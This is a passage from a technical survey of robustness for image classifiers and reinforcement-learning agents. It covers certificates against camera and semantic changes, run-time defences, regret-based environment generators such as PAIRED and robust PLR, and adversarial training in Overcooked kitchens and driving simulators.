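The rotations above turn a flat picture around its centre. A moving camera also changes the perspective, which affects near and far objects differently. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, give the first formal proofs for this case, but only for flat surfaces such as road signs and runways. For a flat surface, one formula links the camera's position to each point's position in the picture, so linear bounds can enclose each pixel as before.

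The certified ranges are small. For a classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified 16% of test pictures for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of up to 1 degree, which is far less than an aviation regulator would want. For a handwritten-digit network, the certified share fell from 76% at 1 degree of sideways turn to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10. They certified no pictures for traffic-sign networks, with turns of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to a metre, although 178 of those checks ran out of time. A missing certificate does not prove that a harmful camera position exists, because the pixel bounds also include pictures that no camera could take.

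Weather and changes of shape have no such formula, but the proof can instead be carried out on a generative model's latent codes. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for networks that steer a car from camera images, including images with altered brightness and motion blur. The proof covers road scenes only as the generative model represents them, so it may not cover scenes the model represents badly.

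Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid training a generator for each change. They work with models that turn pictures and sentences into vectors in the same space, called embeddings, and label a picture with the closest sentence. Two sentences, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in that space. Yang and colleagues turn the part of the picture's embedding that lies in this plane towards the second sentence and leave the rest alone:

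$$\gamma(\varphi)=r(\cos\varphi\; e_1+\sin\varphi\; e_2)+z_\perp$$

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, r is the length of the part being rotated, and z⊥ is the part left unchanged. The boundaries between labels in this space have exact formulas, so the method can find exactly where the label changes. In one example the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then becomes "samosa". The guarantee applies only to embeddings, whereas an attacker supplies photographs, and the method does not prove that a photograph of a real triangular gyoza would have an embedding on the calculated path.

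### Correcting or checking the input at run time

Run-time defences can cover changes for which nobody has a proof of robustness. According to Li and colleagues, unproven defences usually go through a cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with an attack designed for it. A defence's results against attacks that were not designed for it are therefore weak evidence that it works.

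Canonicalisation tries to undo a perturbation before the picture is classified. For example, a small network estimates that the picture has turned by 20 degrees, and the system turns it back. This suits rotation, scaling and shifts, and a simpler rule can restore average brightness. Canonicalisation cannot recover the far side of an object or a road sign hidden behind a van. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) estimates rotation and scale separately and limits each one, because an unconstrained estimator may learn useless corrections, such as squashing the picture into a line. The paper is motivated by ordinary variation in how objects appear. An adaptive attacker would target the estimator, since a wrong angle makes the system rotate an upright picture.

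Purification uses a generative model to redraw the input as a cleaner picture. It can remove fine noise, and might remove snow if the model has learned only from clear scenes. It probably leaves a tilted or darkened picture largely unchanged, because natural photographs include both. It should also remove little from pictures that a diffusion model has generated to look natural, as in the attacks described earlier. The AMRM-Pure results given earlier were for pixel noise, so they don't establish whether purification works against semantic changes. An adaptive attack has to search for inputs that still fool the classifier after purification.

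A generative model can also supply extra views. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) generates views of a radar target from other angles, classifies each one and combines the answers. Accuracy improved under every attack tested and on unaltered images. With the same number of classifier runs, the method was much more robust than pixel-noise smoothing, though generating the views takes extra computation. It protects only where the generated views are accurate, and a changed background or a second object in the scene may appear in all of them. An attacker who knows about the generator could look for an image that stays misleading from every generated angle, so testing only with attacks on the classifier would overstate the protection.

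Detection does not alter the image, but passes doubtful inputs to a person or stops the robot. It can catch fog, strange tints and unusual camera angles if they were rare in training. It is less useful against familiar objects in inconvenient places, such as a trolley across a corridor. False alarms are also a burden. In NIST's phishing example, only about 2% of the samples marked as uncertain were adversarial. Those attackers used simple methods, so the example does not show how well detection would work against an adaptive attacker, who would look for inputs that fool the classifier without triggering the alarm. An attacker who only wants to stop the robot has an easier task, because they can trigger the alarm on purpose.

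A system with several sensors can check one against another. Dim light or a tinted lens affects a camera but not lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *COMMIT* (2024) provides the first certificates for systems that combine sensors, and reports that these systems resisted semantic transformations better than those with one sensor, though the method of combining the readings made a considerable difference. No adaptive attack can succeed inside the certified range, but an attacker may work outside it. One attack that *COMMIT* cites uses physical objects to deceive camera and lidar at the same time. Extra sensors also do little against changes that every sensor reports correctly. If someone parks a trolley in front of the door, both sensors will detect it, but the robot still has to find another way in. Lidar also cannot check the wording of a paper sign.

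A speed cap, or a requirement that a software agent request permission, limits the damage a wrong decision can do.

### Certificates for agents

An image classifier needs one proof per picture, but an agent makes hundreds of decisions that depend on each other. If each camera frame independently has a 99% chance of being certifiable, a 100-frame episode has only a 37% chance of being certifiable throughout. A single changed action can also take the agent somewhere it would not normally go, where the frames are different and earlier proofs do not apply.

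Computation is another obstacle to randomized smoothing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the method usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of samples per input. At 100,000 samples, a robot that makes ten decisions a second would need a million network runs per second. The method was also designed for classification, where each sample counts as a vote for one answer from a fixed list, but a robot arm's movements and a language model's sentences do not come from a fixed list.

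The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Covering one rotation angle in steps took 556 samples in the example above. Two such parameters would need about 309,000 combinations, and three would need about 172 million. Zhao and colleagues varied 25 parameters in their robot scenes.

Smoothing faces a more basic problem than computation when the layout changes, because the defender must apply random versions of the change to each input. A robot can brighten or darken its own camera frame at random and take a vote, but it cannot move the trolley to a thousand random places and average the results. Layout changes also do not add up like brightness shifts, and they can change which action is correct. If the trolley blocks the corridor, an agent that kept to its usual action would drive into it, so a proof that the action stays the same would be useless. The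 defender needs a guarantee about the return instead.

Some certificates do bound the return, but against a narrower kind of attack. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds Gaussian noise to every observation and considers the whole episode at once. The defender plays many noisy episodes and records how often the total reward passes some threshold. If this happens in a share p of them, and the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a combined L2 size of at most B, then under attack the share is at least

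$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

With σ = 0.2, p = 0.9 and an attack budget of B = 0.1, at least 78% of attacked episodes still pass the threshold. This budget covers all frames in the episode combined. Brightening one 84-by-84-pixel Atari frame by 20 levels has an L2 size of about 6.6 on the 0–1 scale, 66 times the budget.

Other certificates for policies have similar limits. *CROP* (2021) gives lower bounds on the total reward when the attacker alters the agent's states within an L2 bound. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers changes to actions as well as observations. It notes that a perturbation at one step may depend on earlier steps, which makes the mathematics harder than for a single image. None of these bounds applies to changes in the environment itself, such as a blocked corridor or a wet floor.

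The closest thing to a semantic certificate for a robot policy covers small shifts of a fixed camera. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* that passing a set of possible images through a large vision network adds error at every layer, until the resulting set of actions is too broad to be useful. They therefore leave the vision network unchanged and measure how far random camera shifts move a short numerical summary of its output. They then train the much smaller network that turns this summary into movements, so that all summaries within that distance lead to similar movements.

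Huang and colleagues get the final guarantee from a separate test. They start the robot from many initial situations, draw one random camera shift for each, and record the largest resulting change in the commanded movement. With 99 such tests, the change in a new random test has at least a 95% probability of staying within the 95th smallest recorded change. Their training reduced this limit while preserving the robot's ability to do its tasks. A comparison version trained on individual adversarial points had a larger limit.

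This suits a camera mount that drifts with heat or wear. It gives no assurance against an attacker who picks the worst angle, because the 95% applies to shifts drawn at random. The test also compares the movements commanded from the two camera positions in the same state, so it does not show where the robot ends up after a series of slightly different movements.

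## How should the generator of training environments be rewarded?

Certificates for agents do not cover changes to the environment itself, so protection against such changes has to come mostly from training in altered environments. In unsupervised environment design, the developer lists what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm called the generator picks the values for each training episode. The generator's reward largely determines whether the agent practises on trivial, useful or impossible environments.

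### Random environments and worst cases

Domain randomisation draws every value at random from a fixed range, regardless of what the agent can already do. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as a generator with a constant reward, which gives it no incentive to produce one environment over another. This works when random environments contain what the agent needs to learn, but they often lack structure. For example, blocks placed at random on a grid rarely form the long walls and dead ends of a maze, so the agent gets little practice with mazes.

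Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, rewards an adversary for lowering the agent's return. The adversary applies forces to a simulated robot as it moves. The robot can learn to keep its balance by training against weak forces, but the adversary has no incentive to limit itself to forces that a robot could withstand.

The same problem arises with layouts. Suppose the delivery robot can train in three corridors. In the first, the door is bricked up, so no robot could deliver anything. In the second, a partition forces a detour that the robot usually gets wrong. In the third, a box stands near the wall, and the robot nearly always gets past it. Regret is the best possible return minus the robot's own return.

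| Corridor | Best possible return | Robot's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricked-up door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Box near the wall | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose a generator can train a robot in three corridors, including one with a bricked-up door and one with a detour. If the generator is rewarded for the robot's low returns, it picks the bricked-up door, where the robot will score 0 however much it practises. If it is rewarded for regret, it picks the detour, where the robot has the most left to learn. Domain randomisation uses each corridor a third of the time.

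In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, against a worst-case adversary that could add a twisting force at each joint. Over 300 training rounds, they raised the adversary's maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal strength. The adversary could then make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. With a regret-based reward for the adversary, the task stayed solvable, and the robot coped better when they later changed its mass and friction.

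### PAIRED

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate that return by training a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, has a protagonist (the agent they want to train), an antagonist (the second agent) and an environment adversary. Each round has four steps.

1. The adversary builds an environment. In the maze experiments it places the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
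2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return:

$$\text{Regret}\approx\max_{\tau^A}U(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U(\tau^P)\big]$$

4. All three networks update. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

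Here τ is one episode and U is its return. If the antagonist earns 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in three episodes and the protagonist earns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the adversary bricks up the door, both agents earn 0, so the adversary gains nothing.

The estimate also favours easy environments among those the protagonist fails. In the maze task, reaching the goal after M of T permitted steps earns 1 − 0.9M/T. With 250 steps allowed, the antagonist earns 0.91 in a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.28 in one it solves in 200. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the adversary earns more from the shorter one. Once the protagonist has learned to solve short mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's ability.

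The estimate is also zero when an environment is solvable but neither agent has learned to solve it. In an alternative design, the adversary chose what to put on each square of the grid in turn. The mazes that the agents solved then had an average path of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary mostly built impossible mazes, which left all three networks with nothing to learn from.

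### What minimax regret guarantees

PAIRED aims for a policy whose largest regret over all permitted environments is as small as possible:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\big[U_\theta(\pi^{*}_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

The parameters θ describe one environment, Θ is the set of all permitted values, and π*_θ is the best policy for that environment alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has such a policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The proof also requires the antagonist and the adversary to do as well as they could by planning together. Without this coordination, it shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

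A low worst-case regret is most useful when the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated. Suppose every success is worth between 75 and 100, every failure is worth between −1 and 0, and some policy succeeds in every permitted environment where success is possible. That policy's regret never exceeds 25. A policy that fails in even one of those environments has a regret of at least 75 there, so minimising the largest regret produces an agent that succeeds in all of them.

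Neither of the other objectives ensures this. Suppose a safe policy earns 75 in each of five environments, and a second policy earns 100 in four of them and 0 in the fifth. The second has the higher average, 80 against 75, so domain randomisation favours it despite the failure. Maximising worst-case return goes wrong when no policy can do well in some of the environments. A policy that earns 0 in two environments then ranks above one that earns 100 and −1, because its lowest return is higher.

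### Replaying the hardest random environments

PAIRED's adversary improves only gradually, so it can be slow to respond when the protagonist changes. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, start instead from prioritised level replay (PLR), which needs no trained adversary. PLR generates environments at random and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a store, which held 4,000 mazes in their experiments. The agent plays a new random maze in about half of the episodes and replays a stored one in the rest.

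Jiang and colleagues replaced PLR's original score with estimates of regret and updated the agent's network only on replayed mazes. The agent still plays new random mazes, but only so that the algorithm can score them. This version, called robust PLR, discards half of the training data.

Training on random environments can pull an agent away from the minimax-regret policy. For example, an agent might face two rare environments, X and Y, and many ordinary ones. One specialist policy earns 1 in X, another earns 1 in Y, and each earns 0 everywhere else. Two compromise policies earn 0.3 in every ordinary environment, but one earns 0.6 in X and 0 in Y, and the other earns 0 in X and 0.6 in Y. Choosing between the specialists by coin toss gives a regret of 0.5 in both X and Y, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible.

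If half of the training episodes are random, the specialists average only 0.25 because they get almost no reward in ordinary environments. The compromise policies average 0.30, so the agent learns those, and its worst-case regret rises to 0.7. If the agent trains only on X and Y, the specialists average 0.5 and the compromise policies average 0.3.

Jiang and colleagues put a limit on this loss. If a share p of the training comes from the regret-maximising part of the system and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

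$$2\,(B^{+}-B^{-})(1-p)$$

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. When the agent learns only from replayed environments, p is effectively 1 and the limit is 0.

Robust PLR has no antagonist, so it estimates regret from the agent's own history. One estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in a maze minus the return its network now predicts. If the highest return was 0.9 and the predicted return is 0.3, the score is 0.6. A solvable maze that the agent has never solved scores close to zero, as it would in PAIRED if neither agent could solve it.

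### Results on mazes and racing tracks

Dennis and colleagues tested trained agents, without further training, on mazes that people had designed. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a spiral labyrinth in 40% of trials and a branching maze in 18%. Agents from worst-case training solved the labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved the branching maze, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither.

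This comparison favoured PAIRED, whose adversary could place 50 blocks while domain randomisation placed only 25. When Jiang and colleagues allowed both methods 50, domain randomisation did better than PAIRED. After about 500 million steps, domain randomisation and the replay methods solved most of the test mazes almost every time, so Jiang and colleagues used 25 blocks for their main comparison to make the differences visible.

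They also tested the methods on a simulated racing car. The generator drew each training track through up to 12 control points. The test used 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to draw with 12 points. The table gives average returns after 250 million steps on mazes and 5 million on racing tracks. Maze returns range from 0 to 1. REPAIRED combines PAIRED's adversary with replay.

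| Training method | Labyrinth | Branching maze | Average of 8 mazes | Average of 20 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 341 |
| Worst-case return | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR did best on average in both tasks, though it made half as many updates as PLR. In the mazes, its agent learned to roughly follow the wall on its right, a strategy that works in many mazes it has never seen.

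PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation in both tasks and nearly failed at racing. Its adversary found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist, which raised the regret estimate without helping the protagonist learn much. The protagonist drove so poorly that it could no longer handle the game's original, easier tracks. A regret-based reward evidently depends on an accurate estimate of regret, and PAIRED bases its estimate on a comparison with another learner, whose strengths may be accidental.

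The methods were compared after the same number of steps, but not the same computing time. For the mazes, 250 million steps took about 40 hours with domain randomisation, 100 with replay and 160 with PAIRED. Robust PLR's lead might shrink if domain randomisation trained for the extra 60 hours.

These tests measure how well an agent generalises to levels that people designed. A good score is only indirect evidence that the agent would resist an attacker, because nobody searched for the maze or track on which the finished agent does worst.

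### Regret that training cannot reduce

Regret can be high even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a T-shaped corridor with the goal at one end of the crossbar, where the agent cannot see which end. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going the wrong way earns −1, so an agent that guesses averages 0. The best policy for each corridor goes to the correct side and earns 1. The regret is therefore 1, and no training can reduce it in both versions of the corridor at once.

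Suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, compared with 1 in the T-shaped corridors, so a generator that maximises regret perfectly will keep choosing corridors. The agent may never learn to solve a maze, but it still satisfies the minimax-regret guarantee because no policy could have a largest regret below 1. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

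The remedy proposed by Beukman et al., ReMiDi, trains in rounds. The first round runs the usual regret game until it settles on the environments with the highest regret. ReMiDi then removes those environments and freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in them. The next round repeats the game on the remaining environments, and the agent can change its behaviour only in situations it can tell apart from the earlier ones. A T-shaped corridor looks different from a maze, so learning to solve mazes doesn't change the agent's guess in the corridor. Beukman et al. prove that each round preserves the original guarantee and never increases the largest regret among the environments not yet removed.

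The problem is clearest in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In the others the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times larger. A random guess in a hidden level averages about −9.7 against a best possible 10, a regret of 19.7, while regret in the visible levels is at most 2. Robust PLR trained its agent almost entirely on hidden levels, and the agent failed even when the answer was visible. The agent trained with ReMiDi did equally well on the hidden levels and always pulled the correct lever on the visible ones.

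Beukman and colleagues also tested walking robots. In some training levels the robot had to walk forward while the environment distorted its movements, and in others it had to guess an arbitrary action and received a large reward or penalty. The table gives average returns on undisturbed walking.

| Robot | Robust PLR | Worst-case return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
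| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The large differences come from levels designed to cause stagnation, so they don't show how much ReMiDi would help with ordinary walking. Undisturbed walking also tests whether the robot learned to walk, rather than how well it withstands interference. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly, they say, because current methods estimate regret imperfectly and so don't keep choosing levels where the agent can't improve. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation worse.

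ReMiDi also has to check whether a sequence of observations could have occurred in an earlier environment. Beukman and colleagues could do this exactly in their experiments, but it would be much harder for a robot with a camera.

### Learnability as an alternative

Some recent methods replace regret with learnability. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a level, the level's learnability is

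$$p\,(1-p)$$

The generator can be rewarded with p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. This reward is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves, and highest when it succeeds half the time. If the delivery robot's returns are read as success rates, the bricked-up door scores 0, the detour 0.16 and the box 0.09. The order is the same as for regret, but calculating the reward doesn't require the best possible return. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues counted a robot scene only if the robot both failed and succeeded in it.

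When the agent never solves a solvable level, regret is at its highest but learnability is zero. Rewarding the generator for learnability therefore ignores such levels, which may be sensible early in training, since the agent has no successes to learn from, but is less sensible in a safety test, because these are the levels an attacker would want.

Learnability does not reliably prevent stagnation either. An agent that guesses at random in the T-shaped corridor succeeds half the time, so the corridor gets the maximum score of 0.25. In the hidden-lever levels, the agent succeeds once in 64 attempts, so those levels score only about 0.015.

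### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The guarantees for PAIRED and robust PLR apply at a Nash equilibrium, but neither method has been proven to reach one in training. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, think PAIRED is unlikely to do so. The original proof treats the game as a finite table of strategies and payoffs. In practice, the agent and the adversary are neural networks that learn in small steps, and they can cycle indefinitely or settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

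Monette and colleagues simplify the adversary's job. It no longer builds environments, but assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of them:

$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\;\sum_i y_i\,s(\pi_x,\lambda_i)+\alpha H(y)$$

Here x is the parameters of the agent's network, y_i is the probability of environment λ_i, and s is that environment's score, for example the agent's regret. As in the search for bad viewpoints, the entropy term H(y), weighted by α, rewards spreading probability across many environments. With this term, the adversary has exactly one best response to any given agent. The adversary stays close to that response because it learns much faster than the agent.

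Under these conditions, Monette and colleagues prove that training at some point reaches a policy that small changes can barely improve. This is the first convergence guarantee for unsupervised environment design, but the result is weaker than the equilibrium in the earlier theorems because the policy may be only locally optimal, and a very different one could have much lower regret. The proof also requires a zero-sum game, in which whatever raises the agent's return lowers the adversary's score by the same amount. This holds when the score is regret or negative return, but not when it is learnability.

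The version that Monette and colleagues recommend in practice departs from the theory. It often replaces low-scoring environments during training, uses a more elaborate learning algorithm and can score environments by learnability. On XLand-MiniGrid, a harder set of grid tasks, it solved considerably more levels than earlier methods only when it scored environments by learnability, so the proof doesn't cover the best result.

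On ordinary mazes with 60 walls, where exact regret is available, the regret version performed much better than the other methods on the solvable mazes where agents did worst. Results on these mazes are closer than average results are to what an attacker might find, although no attacker chose them.

Monette and colleagues also note that replay methods tend to work best when the agent learns from some unfiltered random levels too. This conflicts with the reasoning behind robust PLR, which excludes those levels from training to protect a guarantee that holds only at equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, the extra variety may be more useful than the guarantee.

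### Better regret estimates and a wider choice of environments

Work in 2026 has continued on both estimating regret and generating environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) seeks better estimates of regret, but its guarantee still depends on reaching equilibrium. *Dreaming in Code* uses learnability instead, because exact regret is intractable in complex environments. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which compete in a zero-sum game. This could give the generator more freedom than adjusting a short list of numerical settings, but it still needs a suitable reward.

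Whatever the reward, the guarantee covers only environments that the generator can produce. The Formula One circuits lay outside that set, so the theory does not explain robust PLR's good results on them. Jiang and colleagues warn that agents may not transfer well if the adjustable parameters are a poor match for the environments where the agents will work.

Maze experiments suggest that the range of environments can matter as much as the generator's reward. With 25 blocks and 250 million steps, domain randomisation had an average return of 0.4. With 50 blocks and twice as many steps, it solved most of the test mazes almost every time, so more elaborate methods had little room to improve on it. A developer who can identify the missing variety may gain more by adding it than by changing the reward. For example, training a delivery robot on every possible arrangement of walls would not guarantee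 its performance on a wet floor unless friction was also one of the parameters.

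## How much robustness does training on adversarial environments buy?

An agent with a good average score on unfamiliar mazes can still fail badly in some of them. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view, a task on which such agents had reached human-level average performance. By searching over wall layouts, they found mazes, some surprisingly simple, in which the agents failed to reach the goal. The failures carried over to other agents, including ones with very different network architectures. This suggests a gap in what the agents had practised, which more training might fill.

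*Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement* (Everett, Cobb et al., 2019) uses a similar search for training as well as testing. Its "World Agent" searches a generative model of the environment for worlds where agents score unusually low or high. The paper reports that the agents' behaviour became more desirable when the World Agent was used to change which worlds they trained on.

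To measure what such retraining achieves, researchers need to run new attacks on the retrained agent, because it may have learned to handle only the failures it trained on. They also need a comparison agent whose training was just as varied but involved no adversarial search, since variety alone can make an agent more robust.

### Misplaced items in Overcooked

Wang and Liu, whose attack leaves up to three misplaced items in an Overcooked kitchen, also retrained their agents to withstand it. Playing full games with every combination of items would take too long, so the attack estimates the damage from recordings of the agent in the normal kitchen. At each recorded moment t, the agent prefers some action a*_t. The network's gradient shows how the probability of that action would respond to a small change in the input. For a kitchen that starts as ŝ₀ instead of s₀, the attack adds up these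 responses:

$$J(\hat s_0)=\sum_t \frac{\partial \pi(a_t^{*}\mid s_t)}{\partial s_t}\,(s_0-\hat s_0)$$

J estimates how much less likely the agent's normal actions become over the whole recording. Each item affects the input independently, so the attacker can score every placement once and combine those with the highest scores. The attack skips placements that often occur in the agent's own games, because the agent has already learned to deal with them. The estimate is rough because it treats an extra onion as a small change, assumes the onion stays where it is, and leaves out the consequences of the agent's first mistake.

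The obvious defence is to keep training the agent in the kitchens that the attack finds. Reinforcement learning alone can fail there, because it works by making rewarded actions more frequent, and an agent that never serves soup gets no rewards. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training, therefore starts with a phase of supervised learning. The agent sees a recorded moment with a misplaced onion added and learns to act roughly as it did without the onion. This is usually a reasonable starting point, since an onion on a spare counter seldom gets in the way.

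Copying the old behaviour exactly could teach the agent to ignore every change in the kitchen, so the method softens the old preferences first. A policy network gives each action a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even:

$$\pi^{T}(a)=\frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}$$

Wang and Liu used a temperature of 1.5 instead of the normal 1. If two actions score 2 and 0, this lowers the first action's probability from 88% to 79%. In the second phase, the agent trains by reinforcement learning for 8 million steps, compared with 10 million in its original training. It starts each game in the normal kitchen or in one of ten altered ones, five found by the attack and five chosen at random.

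The table gives average scores in a layout called Cross, for agents that control both cooks. "Extra training" means ordinary training continued for as many steps as the second phase. RADIAL, described earlier, trains against pixel noise. "Diversified starts" uses the same mix of starting kitchens as boosted training but has no supervised phase.

| Training | No attack | Random items | Searched items | Share of score kept under attack |
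|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 | 1% |
| RADIAL | 287.6 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 18% |
| Diversified starts | 391.7 | 173.3 | 90.8 | 23% |
| Boosted training | 459.7 | 279.4 | 196.3 | 43% |

Boosted training helped a great deal, even though the agent practised in only ten altered kitchens. It also raised the agent's score in the normal kitchen. Even after this training, the attack reduced the agent's score by more than half.

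Much of the improvement did not depend on the supervised phase. The average score under attack across all six layouts was 18 with extra training, 129 with diversified starts and 164 with boosted training, so diversified starts account for about three-quarters of the gain. In two layouts, the score under attack was higher with diversified starts than with boosted training.

The comparison measures what the supervised phase adds. It doesn't show how well an agent would do after practising only in random kitchens, because the diversified starts apparently included the five kitchens that the attack had found, so it doesn't establish that ordinary variety accounts for most of the robustness. Other results from Wang and Liu do suggest that variety helps. Before any retraining, agents that had practised with a wide range of partners resisted the attack better than agents that had only played with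 themselves.

RADIAL's result is surprising because its training covers only tiny changes to the input. Under attack, it scored higher than extra training in four layouts, about the same in one and lower in one. RADIAL also lowered the score in the normal kitchen by 20% to 45%. In Cross, the searched items did no more damage to the RADIAL agent than random ones. RADIAL teaches a network to respond little to small input changes. The attack's gradient measures that response, so the attack may have had little to guide it in Cross.

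Wang and Liu kept their evaluation settings the same throughout, which suggests that they reran the attack on each retrained agent, but they don't say so. If they reused the old kitchens instead, they tested the agents partly on kitchens from training. The searched items hurt the boosted agents more than random items did in every layout, as we would expect if the attack was rerun. However, kitchens found by attacking one agent also hurt other agents more than random kitchens did, so this result doesn't show whether Wang and Liu reran the attack. Even a rerun attack could miss the worst placements because it relies on the rough estimate above.

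### Other drivers

The clearest case of attacking retrained agents afresh comes from driving. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, imported 500 recorded traffic scenes into a simulator, using 400 for training and 100 for testing. Their method, closed-loop adversarial training or CAT, changes the path of one other vehicle in each scene. A motion-prediction model proposes 32 paths that this vehicle might take, each with a probability P_i. CAT compares them with the learning car's last five drives through the same scene and chooses the path with the highest value of

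$$P_i\sum_{j=1}^{5}Q_j\,c_{ij}$$

Here Q_j is the probability of drive j under the car's policy. The term c_ij is 0 if the two vehicles never touch and 0.99^k if they first touch at step k.

Suppose the five drives are equally likely, so each Q_j is 0.2. A path with probability 0.1 that hits the car at step 20 in four of the drives scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.82, or about 0.07. A wild swerve with probability 0.01 cannot score more than 0.01, even if it hits the car in every drive. CAT therefore favours dangerous behaviour that a real driver might show.

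CAT computes new attacks as the car learns and its recent drives change. The usual reason, given in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), is that a policy can overfit to a fixed set of scenes. Recomputing attacks is practical because CAT needs only about three seconds per scene, while STRIVE, an earlier method with similar success against trained drivers, needs two and a half minutes.

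Zhang and colleagues trained four driving policies and tested each on the 100 unused scenes, first with the recorded traffic and then with new attacks that CAT generated against that policy. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, attacked | Route completed, recorded traffic | Route completed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9 | 43.3 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
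| Hand-written attack rules | 15.6 | 30.3 | 62.4 | 56.7 |
| Attacks computed once, before training | 17.2 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 63.5 |
| CAT | 13.4 | 28.2 | 72.5 | 67.6 |

Training on attacks computed once reduced the crash rate under attack by about six percentage points, and recomputing the attacks during training reduced it by another nine. The hand-written rules reduced crashes almost as much, but they made the car so cautious that it completed less of its route even in recorded traffic. CAT avoided this drop in route completion, but its car still crashed in more than a quarter of the attacked scenes, and those attacks came from the same generator used in its training.

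*SEAL* (2024) tests retrained drivers more broadly, on its own generated scenes, scenes from earlier methods, and real recordings of safety-relevant situations. It reports task success more than 20% higher than the best earlier methods. The real recordings are the most informative test because no training generator produced them.

In some attacks the car cannot avoid a crash, such as when another vehicle suddenly hits it from behind out of a blind spot. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scenes teach the car nothing useful and may also make it too timid to drive normally.

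They define a scene as solvable if at least one policy could get through it safely. Nobody can check every possible policy, so they use a rule-based expert driver to help build pairs of preferred and rejected scenes, then fine-tune the generator towards the preferred kind. A second model predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, without running the simulator, and training concentrates on scenes that match the policy's current weaknesses.

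Mei and colleagues report up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baseline methods, with fewer collisions and more completed routes in both normal and adversarial traffic. The gain in normal traffic matters because an overly cautious driving policy would complete fewer routes there. The result also suggests that the most damaging attack is often a poor training example.

### Robot arms

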